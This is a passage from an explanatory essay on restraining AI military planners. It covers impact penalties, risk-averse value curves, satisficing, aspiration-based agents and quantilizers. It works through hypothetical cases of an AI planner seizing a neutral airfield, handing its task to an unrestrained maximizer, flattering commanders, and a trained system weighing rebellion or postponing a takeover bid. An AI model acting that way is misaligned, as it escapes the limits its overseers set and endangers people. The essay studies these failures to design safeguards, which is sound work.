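Instead of pricing every means separately, designers could penalize the planner for the changes it makes to the world. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a hypothetical system that carries out its task with as few side effects as possible. In one version, the system predicts what would happen if it did nothing, and its objective penalizes each plan according to how far the expected outcome departs from that prediction. For the strait planner, the score would be

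S = P − λD,

where P is the success probability, D is the expected distance between the world after the plan and the world in which the planner does nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *The mathematics of reduced impact* points out that when the utility has an upper bound, as it does for a 0–1 goal, everything comes down to weighting the utility against the penalty.

This approach would cover the forgotten missiles and the seized airfield, because both change the world even if nobody listed them. According to Arbital, the approach is attractive because "few side effects" may be a simpler idea to teach a system than a complete list of bad effects. But "few side effects" has proved difficult to define, and several of the known problems would matter to a military planner.

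Telling a planner to minimize its impact may not make it stop, because success has consequences that the planner could then act to offset. In Arbital's example, a system told to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. A planner told to keep a strait open could similarly destroy the launchers threatening it and then keep merchant ships in port, because renewed trade would also be a change. Designers could exempt everything that follows from success, but a permanent occupation of the coast might then be allowed as a consequence of keeping the strait open. To separate the wanted effects from the unwanted ones, designers would have to specify what they value, which a general impact measure was meant to make unnecessary.

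The comparison with doing nothing can also go wrong when one system backs up another, as armed forces often arrange for important functions. Arbital describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that the result would be almost the same without it, so each assigns itself almost no impact, even though their combined impact is large. Two AI planners at separate headquarters could likewise use all 100 packages between them while each receives only a small penalty.

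The penalty can also fail in chaotic situations. If small actions eventually change almost everything, as they can in the weather, every plan may incur the maximum penalty, which then no longer affects which plan the system chooses. A long war might have a similar effect on a planner that looks far enough ahead.

Setting λ is also harder than setting a price per package. If λ is too low, the penalty barely matters, and if it is too high, the planner works only to reduce its impact. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. A system with that penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of enormous penalties even smaller.

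Minimizing impact can itself become an extreme aim. Arbital imagines a system that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would have been in without the system. A strait planner might try to control neighbouring governments or markets to stop them from reacting to the operation, which would take more force. The problem of the nines applies here too, because there may always be a little more impact to remove. As Arbital notes, a system searching for ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact would tend to break any measure with even a subtle flaw. *Towards a New Impact Measure* therefore requires that an advanced system have no clever strategy for evading the measure. It proposes a formula that it says seems to go a long way towards neutralizing a system's drives to protect itself and acquire resources.

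An impact measure might be useful even if it couldn't tell good effects from bad ones. Arbital suggests using it to list a plan's effects by size, so that the people in charge could question the largest before the system acted. This would be safe only if the list included every large effect. In the strait example, the list would include the seizure of the neighbour's airfield, and the commander could remove that from the plan before any aircraft took off.

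## What diminishing returns do to the appetite for resources and risk

When the objective penalizes the use of force, the planner with the limited order stops at 30 packages because each further package adds less than the last to the chance of reopening the strait. These diminishing returns come from the launchers, the coastline and the weapons, and designers cannot change them by rewriting the objective. Diminishing returns can also come from how the objective scores results, which designers can choose. For example, they could give the planner much more credit for the first 20 launchers it destroys than for the next 20.

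### Two curves that look alike

The two kinds can even produce the same formula. Suppose the designers of the open-ended planner in the illustration stop scoring the number of launchers destroyed, n, and score 1 − e^(−n/20) instead. Each package destroys two launchers, so a plan with x packages scores 1 − e^(−x/10), which is also the limited planner's success probability. If each package used subtracts 0.005 from the score, both planners stop at 30 packages. If the designers replace the 20 with 40, the open-ended planner stops at 46. They can't adjust the limited planner's success probability this way, because it is a forecast.

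Diminishing returns can't moderate a planner with a limited, all-or-nothing end state, because that end state has only two values. The shape of a value curve can affect a planner's attitude to risk only if the objective assigns different values to at least three results.

### How a concave value curve discourages gambles

When a planner's value function is concave, each additional unit of a resource adds less value than the last. Suppose the resource is control of the coast, and one unit is the stretch overlooking the strait. One plan is certain to secure that unit. Another is to try to conquer the whole region, with a 10 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 90 percent chance of ending with none. If r units are worth u(r) = 1 − e^(−r), the safe plan has an expected value of 0.63 and the gamble 0.10, so the planner chooses the safe plan. If value is linear, so that every unit is worth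 the same, the safe plan has an expected value of 1 and the gamble 10, so the planner tries to conquer the region.

The first planner would still choose the safe plan if the prize were bigger. The planner's utility curve never rises above 1, so a 10 percent chance of any prize is worth at most 0.10. The safe plan's payoff would have to fall to about a tenth of a unit before the gamble became as attractive.

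The same kind of curve makes the planner more cautious about the neutral neighbour's airfield. The planner that counted launchers would seize it at any chance of success above one third, but a planner whose value is 1 − e^(−n/20) would need a chance of about two thirds.

But if the seizure were certain to work, the planner would still choose it, because it could then destroy 240 launchers, which scores slightly higher than destroying 200. A concave curve discourages gambles but not safe accumulation, although it does allow a small penalty to deter that accumulation. The 40 extra launchers now add only about 0.00004 to the score, so a penalty of 0.0001 for violating the neighbour's territory would outweigh them. Under the plain launcher count, even a penalty worth 30 launchers was too small.

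### How a pass-or-fail standard reverses the preference

Now suppose success requires one full unit of coast and anything less counts as failure. If the safe plan can secure only 0.9 units, it scores 0. The attempt to conquer the region scores 0.10, so the planner chooses it.

| Value of r units (illustration) | 1 unit for certain | 0.9 units for certain | 10% chance of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
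| Linear: r | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Concave: 1 − e^(−r) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Threshold: 1 if r is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

A limited end state with strict termination criteria has this threshold built in. If the criterion is thirty days in which ships cross without attack, a ceasefire that is sure to last only 27 days scores nothing. A surprise attack on the enemy's capital with a 10 percent chance of ending the missile threat scores 0.10, even if it otherwise leads to a general war. The threshold planner seeks no more than one unit when it can be sure of getting it, but when the safe plans fall just short, it chooses a reckless plan that might succeed.

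Designers can soften the threshold by giving partial credit, so that 27 quiet days are worth nearly as much as 30. They can also score some failures below others. If a general war counts as −1, the surprise attack has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is worse than the 0 for stopping with the strait closed. Either change moves away from a simple finished-or-unfinished objective.

### Gambling for resurrection

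Political scientists have studied a similar incentive in leaders who are losing wars. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed how citizens can control a head of state who knows more than they do about a foreign intervention. If citizens remove leaders who lose, a leader facing defeat has little left to lose personally. Fighting on may save the leader's career even when peace would be better for the citizens, who suffer most of the harm if the war goes badly.

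In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that a losing leader's incentive to take risks depends on what happens to leaders after different kinds of defeat. A democratic leader usually loses only office. A dictator with a strong repressive apparatus can often survive a modest defeat. In regimes between the two, leaders risk exile, prison or death after even a small defeat, so settling for one doesn't protect them. Goemans found this pattern in imperial Germany, whose leaders expanded their war aims in the First World War as their prospects worsened. In February 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, although it was likely to bring the United States into the war, as it did in April.

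Germany's leaders may instead have expected the submarine campaign to succeed. In December 1916 the chief of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, predicted that the submarines would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Historians can't easily tell from the decision alone whether leaders believed this mistaken forecast or knowingly took a long shot.

Statistical work on how conflicts start gives mixed support to the theory of gambling for resurrection. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory predicts. Their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), distinguishes between ways of losing office. Leaders who expected a coup or revolt had much to gain from conflict, while those who expected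 to lose an election had little. This evidence bears only indirectly on the theory, because starting a conflict is a different decision from prolonging a losing one. It does suggest that the danger of losing power matters less than whether gambling would leave the leader any worse off.

An AI planner whose objective gives every failure the same score has no more reason to accept a small defeat than the leaders Goemans described, even though it has no career to save.

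### Agents that stop when their resources run out

Limited resources can have the same effect on a planner whose value is linear. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, modelled an agent that starts with a budget and chooses an action each round. The result raises or lowers the budget, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. Its only objective is to maximize total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

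The agent can never lose more than it has. In one example, an AI assistant has one round left and a budget of 10, which represents the user's remaining patience. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of earning 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 20, for a true expected value of 7. An extreme answer has a 95 percent chance of earning 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100, for a true expected value of 4.5. But the assistant can lose only 10 points either way, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to it and the extreme answer 9, and it gives the extreme answer.

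Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and the time remaining. With an ample budget, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget and many rounds to come, it tends to protect itself, because it would lose all its future rewards if it ran out. With a small budget near the end, it ignores how large its losses might be. These results assume a single resource, known probabilities and perfect calculation, and none of these assumptions holds in war.

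A strike planner with ten packages left on the last day of a campaign is in this last position if its score stops changing when its packages run out. If a raid fails, the planner loses ten packages, whether or not the raid also provokes a wider war that the government must then fight. In the model, a heavier penalty on the disaster doesn't help, because the agent still can't lose more than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the designer must instead reward an alternative that cannot lead to the disaster, such as withdrawing the aircraft intact. The −1 for a general war would deter a planner whose score can keep falling after its forces are gone.

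Designers could also extend the planner's horizon beyond the campaign, so that surviving aircraft still have value to it. In one of the model's computed cases, the agent stopped taking a risky action when its horizon grew from 100 rounds to 200. However, a planner that values its forces for later campaigns also has a reason to preserve and enlarge them, which is one of the convergent incentives a limited end state was meant to weaken.

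### Why force can be worth most near parity

So far the success probability in the illustration has risen fastest with the first package. That may be reasonable for scattered launchers that can't combine against an attack, but two forces shooting at each other can behave differently. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described such a fight in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side, and suppose that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and all are equally effective. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

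dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. It follows that A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. If A starts larger and B fights to the last unit, the number of A's survivors is

√(A₀² − B₀²),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. This is Lanchester's square law.

With 100 units against 80, the larger side wins with √(10,000 − 6,400) = 60 survivors. With 120 against 80, it has 89. The 20 additional units produce 29 more survivors because the enemy dies faster and does less damage. The gain is larger near parity. With 80 against 80, neither side has survivors, so going from 80 units to 100 produces 60 survivors, three times the number of units added. Far above parity, each added unit produces only slightly more than one additional survivor.

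If only victory counts, units that still leave a side below parity achieve nothing by themselves, and the few that take it past parity decide the battle. Diminishing returns may therefore begin only after the planner has won superiority, and a planner that is slightly behind has an especially strong reason to gather more units.

A penalty on force has a less gradual effect here. Suppose victory is worth 1, each unit sent carries a penalty of 0.005, and the planner estimates that the enemy has between 60 and 100 units, with every number equally likely. The first 60 units bring no chance of victory. Each of the next 40 adds 2.5 percentage points, which is worth five times the penalty, so the planner sends 100 units. If the penalty rises to 0.011 per unit, the total for 100 units exceeds the value of victory and the planner sends none. No penalty would make it send a smaller force, such as 30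 units.

The equations fit some real battles better than others. J. H. Engel, in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), found that they closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tested several versions against daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that neither the square law nor its standard rivals fit particularly well. The exact survivor counts are therefore not very reliable. But the threshold near parity doesn't depend on them, because there is such a threshold in any fight that the stronger side usually wins.

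### The case for training AI systems to be risk-averse

Designers can write a value curve directly into a program that ranks plans by score. A trained system may end up with goals nobody wrote down, and some researchers want to shape its attitude to risk as a second line of defence. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill set out the case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose training AI systems to value resources, such as money and computing power, according to

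u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly the value of more wealth diminishes. This is the concave curve from the coastline example, applied to the system's own resources.

Diminishing returns are meant to make cooperation attractive to a system that has acquired the wrong goals. Suppose the system believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of giving it control of everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it values resources linearly, it would need an offer of more than half of everything to cooperate. With a risk-aversion coefficient α of 0.01 per dollar, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the system thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, so it might be enough for the system to have roughly the intended attitude to risk. But too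 much risk aversion could lead a system to prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning much more with less certainty.

This curve has constant absolute risk aversion, so the system treats a given gamble the same way however much it already owns. If it rejects one gamble, it also rejects a long series of independent gambles of the same kind. That would be useful in a campaign, where a planner faces many small chances to take a risk for more force.

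The argument works only while rebellion is riskier than cooperation. Forethought concedes that an extremely powerful system might be so sure of winning that no offer could be more certain, and hopes that less powerful systems can help align it before then. The same problem arises when a military planner's side has superior forces. Once seizing the airfield is nearly certain to work, risk aversion is no longer a reason to leave it alone.

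Risk aversion can even favour force if force makes the outcome more predictable. Forethought discusses a system that might seek control to protect its plans from unpredictable events. It argues that this motive makes rebellion only slightly more appealing and that a slightly larger payment would outweigh it. A planner that receives no payment for restraint lacks that incentive, and it might destroy an enemy airbase merely to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

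### Threats, thresholds and other objections

In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliot Callender objected that a system trained to avoid risk is still a maximizer and will direct all its effort at avoiding risk. A defender of the proposal agreed that the system is a maximizer but answered that its aim is less dangerous. Such a system would choose a high probability of softening a disaster over a low probability of preventing it altogether, so it would be less likely to make a risky bid for total control.

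Threats may matter more in war. The curve is bounded above but not below. In the coastline illustration, losing five units would score 1 − e⁵, or about −147, while no gain can score more than 1, so a 1 percent chance of that loss would outweigh any gain. One commenter imagined a foreign adversary threatening to destroy an AI system's data centres unless it secretly helped. The reply was that the developers are in a stronger position to make demands, since they can watch the system closely and withdraw its pay, and since the "adversary" might be a test. The system would then give in only if the adversary could tie its threat to the system's behaviour more tightly than the developers could tie their protection to it. The developers' advantages seem smaller in a war, where the enemy is plainly real and may already be striking data centres.

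Another objection resembles the problem of parity. If a war is winner-take-all, resources have almost no value until there are enough to make victory plausible, and around that point each addition is worth more than the last. One of the proposers accepted this but thought such cases unlikely. He argued that the system becomes risk-averse again if it assigns even a small probability to the possibility that resources could soften a defeat. It therefore matters whether a military planner's objective gives any value to partial results, such as an evacuation or a negotiated convoy route.

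Risk aversion could also make a planner tell commanders what they want to hear. If a system is paid only when people accept its advice, agreeable advice is the safe choice. The author proposed paying the system for following instructions whether or not people adopt its advice, with a bonus later if the advice proves sound. A staff that scored an AI planner by how often the commander approved its plans would create the incentive this arrangement is meant to remove.

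Risk-averse systems might also just postpone a bid for power, which would deprive people of early warnings. In another exchange about *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal replied that people could pay such systems for help that would reduce later risks more than catching a failed takeover would. A critic expected the evidence from such deals to be much less compelling.

### What training has achieved

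Only experiments can show whether training produces the right attitude, and the main difficulty is that developers can safely train only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then offered it hypothetical gambles of astronomical size. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 percent of the time before training and about 70 percent of the time after training with the best methods. A failure rate near 30 percent is far too high for a safeguard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also found that leading models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, so tests at a single scale can mislead.

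In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil risk aversion through a written description of the model's character instead of worked answers to gambles. The description told the model that it was "risk-averse, not timid" and specified the curve with α at 0.01. After training, two Gemma models behaved almost as if the description were in their prompt, while two Qwen models changed much less. When models could divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu of options, those trained on worked answers often staked everything on the gamble. The larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

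In a headquarters, the first error could commit the whole force to an operation unlikely to succeed, and the second could lead to sound operations being rejected. Dhoot and colleagues also found that all four models came to favor immediate rewards more, a side effect that could lead a planner to neglect what happens after a quick success. In the Gemma models, the new caution carried over strongly from money to computing time but only weakly to decisions about saving lives.

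## Accepting a plan that is good enough

Caps, concave value curves and penalties for using force change how a planner scores plans or which plans it may consider, but the planner still picks the plan with the highest score. Designers could instead have the planner accept any plan that meets a set standard. This is called satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) for an idea he had published a year earlier.

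### Simon's house seller and chess player

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed that people who cannot know or calculate everything divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then take the first option they find that leads to a satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would then both be satisfactory. The seller would prefer the higher one, but may have to answer the first offer before the second arrives. Economists usually assumed that a decision maker attaches a value to every possible outcome and works out which option is best, but Simon saw no evidence that people do this in complex situations.

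The rule saves a lot of work. In two chess positions that Simon examined, the next sixteen moves could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, but a player looking for a good move instead of the best one needed to consider fewer than 100 of them. Simon also applied the idea to national mobilization plans, which are feasible if they stay within the available workforce and steel capacity. Planners who require only that the result exceed some amount can check this as one more limit, without asking whether a better plan exists.

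Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce Simon's basic model to three steps. The decision maker sets an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, then searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed time, they adjust the level and resume the search. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When people can't list the possible outcomes in advance, satisficing can do better than far more complex methods. This is usually the case in war, so a military AI planner might have reason to satisfice even if nobody worried about the planner's incentives.

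Simon proposed satisficing to reduce the thinking that decisions require, and his rule does not favour gentle options over violent ones. The first satisfactory plan a military planner finds could be a massive attack.

### A 95 percent standard for the strait

In the formal version used in AI safety, a plan a is acceptable if

E[U(a)] ≥ t,

where E[U(a)] is the plan's expected utility and t is the threshold. For the strait planner, expected utility is simply the probability of success, so a threshold of 0.95 accepts every plan with at least a 95 percent chance of reopening the strait.

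The limited end state sets a threshold for outcomes. A planner that maximizes its chance of meeting that threshold uses all 100 strike packages if force carries no penalty. Satisficing adds a second threshold for plans, which a plan can meet without being the best.

In the illustration, 30 packages give a 95 percent chance of success, so the rule accepts all 71 plans from 30 to 100 packages. If the planner picks one of them at random, it uses 65 packages on average, more than twice what the standard requires. It uses more than 50 packages about 70 percent of the time and only 30 once in 71 picks. A planner that examines plans from the smallest upward and stops at the first acceptable one uses 30, while one that starts with the largest uses 100. All three planners have the same goal and threshold, so the restraint comes from the order of the search.

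Even when the planner picks a plan at random, the average amount of force depends on what the designers count as a plan, which they may never have thought of as a decision about force. If every different selection from the 100 packages is a separate plan, the average falls from 65 packages to about 50, because there are far more ways to choose 50 packages than to choose 30 or 100.

The threshold could also change over time. Simon suggested that people raise their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. A planner that did the same would find 95 percent easy to reach and might raise its threshold to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, using more force each time. Simon expected such adjustments to leave only about one satisfactory option. For a planner with plentiful forces, that option would be close to the maximizer's choice.

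### The least force that suffices

Designers can remove the dependence on search order by telling the planner to use the fewest packages that give a 95 percent chance of success. The planner then uses 30, as it did with a penalty of 0.005 per package. The two rules give different results if the packages are more or less effective than expected.

| Effectiveness of each package (illustration) | Least force for a 95% chance | Packages used with a price of 0.005 | Chance of success with that price |
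|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as expected | 15 | 18 | 97% |
| As expected | 30 | 30 | 95% |
| Half as expected | 60 | 46 | 90% |
| A quarter as expected | 120 | 64 | 80% |

As the job becomes harder, the planner penalized for using force accepts a lower chance of success. The planner with a fixed standard of 95 percent keeps adding packages, however many it takes, because its objective gives no credit for a 94 percent chance.

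In the last row, the planner needs 120 packages but has only 100, which give a 92 percent chance of success. This is below the 95 percent standard, so no plan is acceptable. Simon described two responses, lowering the aspiration level or looking for new options, and he thought more persistent decision makers would rely more on the second. The strait planner's new options include seizing the neutral neighbour's airfield. Suppose the airfield could support 40 extra packages and a failed seizure would again lose ten. A plan that begins with the seizure would then meet the standard if the seizure had about a 74 percent chance of working. The planner did not need the airfield when 30 packages were enough, but now the only acceptable plan includes seizing it. Designers can prevent this by having the planner report that no plan meets the standard and letting the commander decide whether to lower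 it or call off the operation.

Minimizing force also selects for optimistic forecasts. Suppose a staff submits ten ways of attacking the launchers, each of which needs 30 packages for a 95 percent chance of success. Because of errors, the staff's estimates range from 24 to 36. A planner that minimizes force picks the plan estimated at 24, which has a 91 percent chance of success with that many packages. A planner that accepted any plan above the threshold would be less biased, because it wouldn't search for the lowest estimate.

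The rule can also favour haste. If 20 packages would be enough tonight, while the launchers stand close together, but 30 would be needed next week, the planner chooses to attack tonight even if diplomats need the week. Arbital suggests that systems that minimize their side effects too hard should instead accept an impact that is "pretty low". The strait planner could likewise accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success and at most 35 packages. That leaves six plans, using from 30 to 35 packages, and it matters little which one the planner picks.

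### Handing the task to a maximizer

A planner that can delegate work or rewrite its own program has another way to meet its standard. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. He compares two agents that differ only in how they choose: the maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes picks a lower one. Having the maximizer present therefore yields at least as much expected utility as having the satisficer present, unless others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This is easier when the original strategy is complicated and the change to a maximizer is simple.

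The strait planner could hand its task to another program and instruct it to maximize the chance that the strait reopens. That program would use all 100 packages and succeed with 99.995 percent probability. The handover therefore meets the 95 percent standard, even though it removes the restraint that the standard was meant to provide.

This shows only that the satisficer may hand over the task. It has no reason to prefer doing so if it already has another acceptable plan. But one of Armstrong's readers constructed a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to a round where she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. If she remains a satisficer, she will take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is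 (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, so her expectation is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

Sally's problem comes from judging one decision at a time. Another reader pointed out that if she instead chose a complete strategy at the start, including refusing the nine paperclips, she would not need to rewrite herself. She would act like a maximizer in this game, but in a game with several acceptable strategies she could still choose one that isn't the best.

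Another objection was that a proper satisficer has the limit in its utility function, so it gets no extra value from more than nine paperclips and would gain nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and he and the objector agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The strait planner with a limited end state and no threshold for plans is a bounded maximizer of this kind.

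Arbital extends the argument to changes much smaller than a full handover. At many steps in its reasoning, a system could as easily take the top-ranked solution as a random good one, since its standard permits both. The strait planner might use a separate program to find the most destructive flight plan for each package, for example, and the 95 percent rule would allow it. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but may also approve of others. Arbital makes an exception for a system that reasons only with fixed, known procedures that never maximize, provided the system builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

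The objection therefore applies only if the planner can create a maximizer, for example by writing software or giving instructions to other systems. A program that only chooses a number of packages between 0 and 100 cannot do this. A limit on force helps if the planner counts everything its subordinates use. With a limit of 35 packages, it would not hand the task to a program that it expected to use 100. But a subordinate program might still keep working after the planner had finished, a danger that another of Armstrong's readers considered more common.

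### Why acceptable plans often keep more options open

A satisficer might seek resources even without handing over its task. Alexander Turner's work on shuffled rewards first dealt with agents that choose perfectly. He and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to satisficers and many other kinds of decision maker in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

A choice of fruit illustrates the result. One basket holds a cherry, and another holds an apple and a banana. An agent values one fruit at 10, another at 6 and the third at 1, and it picks at random among the fruits worth at least 5. The values can be assigned in six ways. In two of them, the cherry is worth 1, so the agent always takes from the larger basket. In the other four, the cherry and one other fruit are worth at least 5, so the agent is equally likely to take from either basket. No assignment makes it favour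 the cherry. With a threshold of 8, only one fruit qualifies, and the agent takes from the larger basket in four of the six assignments.

In the general theorem, the fruits stand for outcomes that an agent can bring about, and the larger basket stands for a position that keeps more of them available, such as staying in operation. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

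The proof assumes that the agent's choice depends on the expected utility of each option and not on its label, so that swapping the values of the apple and the cherry also swaps the agent's chances of choosing them. The outcomes must also be symmetric enough for such swaps to turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Finally, the agent must be able to reach the outcomes it selects. A program that picks a late level of Pac-Man at random and can play well enough to reach it has to keep Pac-Man alive, but one that presses buttons at random soon loses. The theorem may also not apply to a planner that imitates human staffs, because such a planner may favour familiar plans whatever their expected utility.

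The theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function, so Thorstad's objection to predictions from shuffled rewards applies here too. Turner himself has questioned how far reasoning about reward functions applies to trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that the reward used in training shapes how a system makes decisions but need not become what the system pursues.

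But a similar effect appears in the illustration even when the goal is fixed. Suppose the planner is certain that it could seize the neighbour's airfield and gain 20 packages. Without the airfield it has 71 acceptable plans, with 30 to 100 packages. With the airfield it has 91, with 30 to 120. A random pick among all 162 plans includes the seizure 56 percent of the time, although the planner doesn't need the airfield and scores no higher for having it. More acceptable plans begin with the seizure because the planner can do more afterwards. Searching upward from the least force would avoid this, and so might sampling from plans that human staffs would make, which is the idea behind quantilizers.

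### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

A threshold sets no upper limit, so if any plan meets it, the maximizer's plan does too. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies agents that aim at a target instead. In its simplest design, the agent must make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number, which the project calls an aspiration. In 2024, the project described its work as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

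Such an agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected values that it could achieve. One method is to mix a plan that falls short with a plan that overshoots. If the plans have expected values a and b and the target is e, the agent chooses the second plan with probability

p = (e − a)/(b − a).

SatisfIA points out that randomizing to meet a target could be catastrophic. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The strait planner could meet a target of 95 percent by sending all 100 packages with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise sending nothing. On average it would use 95 packages, far more than the random satisficer.

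SatisfIA's algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. At each step it picks one action whose expected result is at or below the target and another whose expected result is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall expected result equal the target. After each outcome, it adjusts the target for the next step so that the average over all possible courses of events still equals the original target.

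*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to several quantities at once. The agent receives a set of acceptable combinations, such as at least a 95 percent chance that the strait reopens and at most a 1 percent chance of a general war. It never combines these into a single score, so people still have to set the limits but don't have to decide how much risk of war a percentage point of success is worth.

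The algorithm works out combinations of expected results that the agent can still reach. It selects one action freely, perhaps for safety, and several others that can move the expected results back toward the acceptable set. It then chooses among these actions at random, giving the first the highest probability that keeps the average within the set. Dima and colleagues proved that the agent meets its aspiration whenever that is possible, but their proof assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, and that the situation has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. An enemy who changes tactics would undermine the first assumption.

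### Holding back from certain success

An exact target can require the planner to turn down a perfect solution. Suppose the enemy offers to withdraw its launchers and the planner is certain the offer is genuine. Accepting would reopen the strait without using any packages, but the probability of success would be 100 percent, and the planner's target is exactly 95 percent. To meet that target, the planner could accept the offer with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise leave the strait closed, or it could refuse and launch an attack with 30 packages. A planner that only needed a success probability of at least 95 percent could accept the offer.

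SatisfIA recommends intervals instead of exact values for a different reason. Policies that hit a number exactly have to be very precise, and the project considers such unusual policies potentially dangerous. An interval from 95 to 99 percent would limit the strait planner to between 30 and 46 packages if it chose a single attack, but it would still prevent the planner from accepting the enemy's offer outright. Raising the top of the interval to 100 percent would allow the planner to accept the offer, but it would also allow the attack with 100 packages, as satisficing did.

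However, a ceiling on success limits force only indirectly, and fails when success is easy to achieve. Dima and colleagues' design lets the planner limit force directly. Its aspiration could be a success probability of at least 95 percent and an expected use of no more than 35 packages. Accepting the offer meets both conditions, but sending all 100 packages for certain exceeds the limit on packages. Because that limit applies to the average, the planner could still send all 100 with a probability of about 8 percent and send about 29 otherwise. A hard cap of 35 would rule that out too.

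Even a planner that starts with only a minimum might later limit how much it achieves. In the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, the range of acceptable results tends to shrink from step to step, so "at least 95 percent" can turn into a range with a ceiling. They see this as an advantage because the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. In a military operation, however, the planner might pass up an easy and harmless gain halfway through.

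The SatisfIA project aims to use the freedom that aspirations leave to choose safer actions, but minimizing simple safety measures has produced extreme behavior. In one example, an agent must end the week with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. When it minimized a measure of how extreme its remaining target was, it harvested the maximum on the first two days. When it minimized a measure of how extreme each day's harvest was, it did nothing for four days and had to harvest the maximum on the last two. A strike planner with similar rules might open with its heaviest attacks or put them off until the deadline. The project therefore recommends using safety measures to bias a partly random choice of actions rather than minimizing them.

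An upper limit on success also leaves part of the handover problem unsolved. It would rule out a simple handover to a program that maximizes the chance of reopening the strait, but the planner might still cause other systems to maximize something else. SatisfIA acknowledges that its agents would need a further rule against causing others to maximize, and leaves that rule outside the project's scope.

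## Sampling from the better plans that human staffs would make

A planner that picks at random among acceptable plans is only as restrained as the plans on its list. In the strait illustration, the list ran up to 100 packages because it included every possible plan, even those no human staff would propose. A quantilizer instead draws on a trusted source of plans, called its base distribution, such as the plans human staffs would write for the same mission. It scores these plans and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q.

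Jessica Taylor introduced the design in *Quantilizers* (2016) while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper*, describes such a system as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score steers it towards better-than-average plans, and the base distribution keeps it among plans that people might have chosen.

### How a quantilizer chooses

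Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution produces plan a. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and, starting from the top, keeps them until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of the kept plans with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q.

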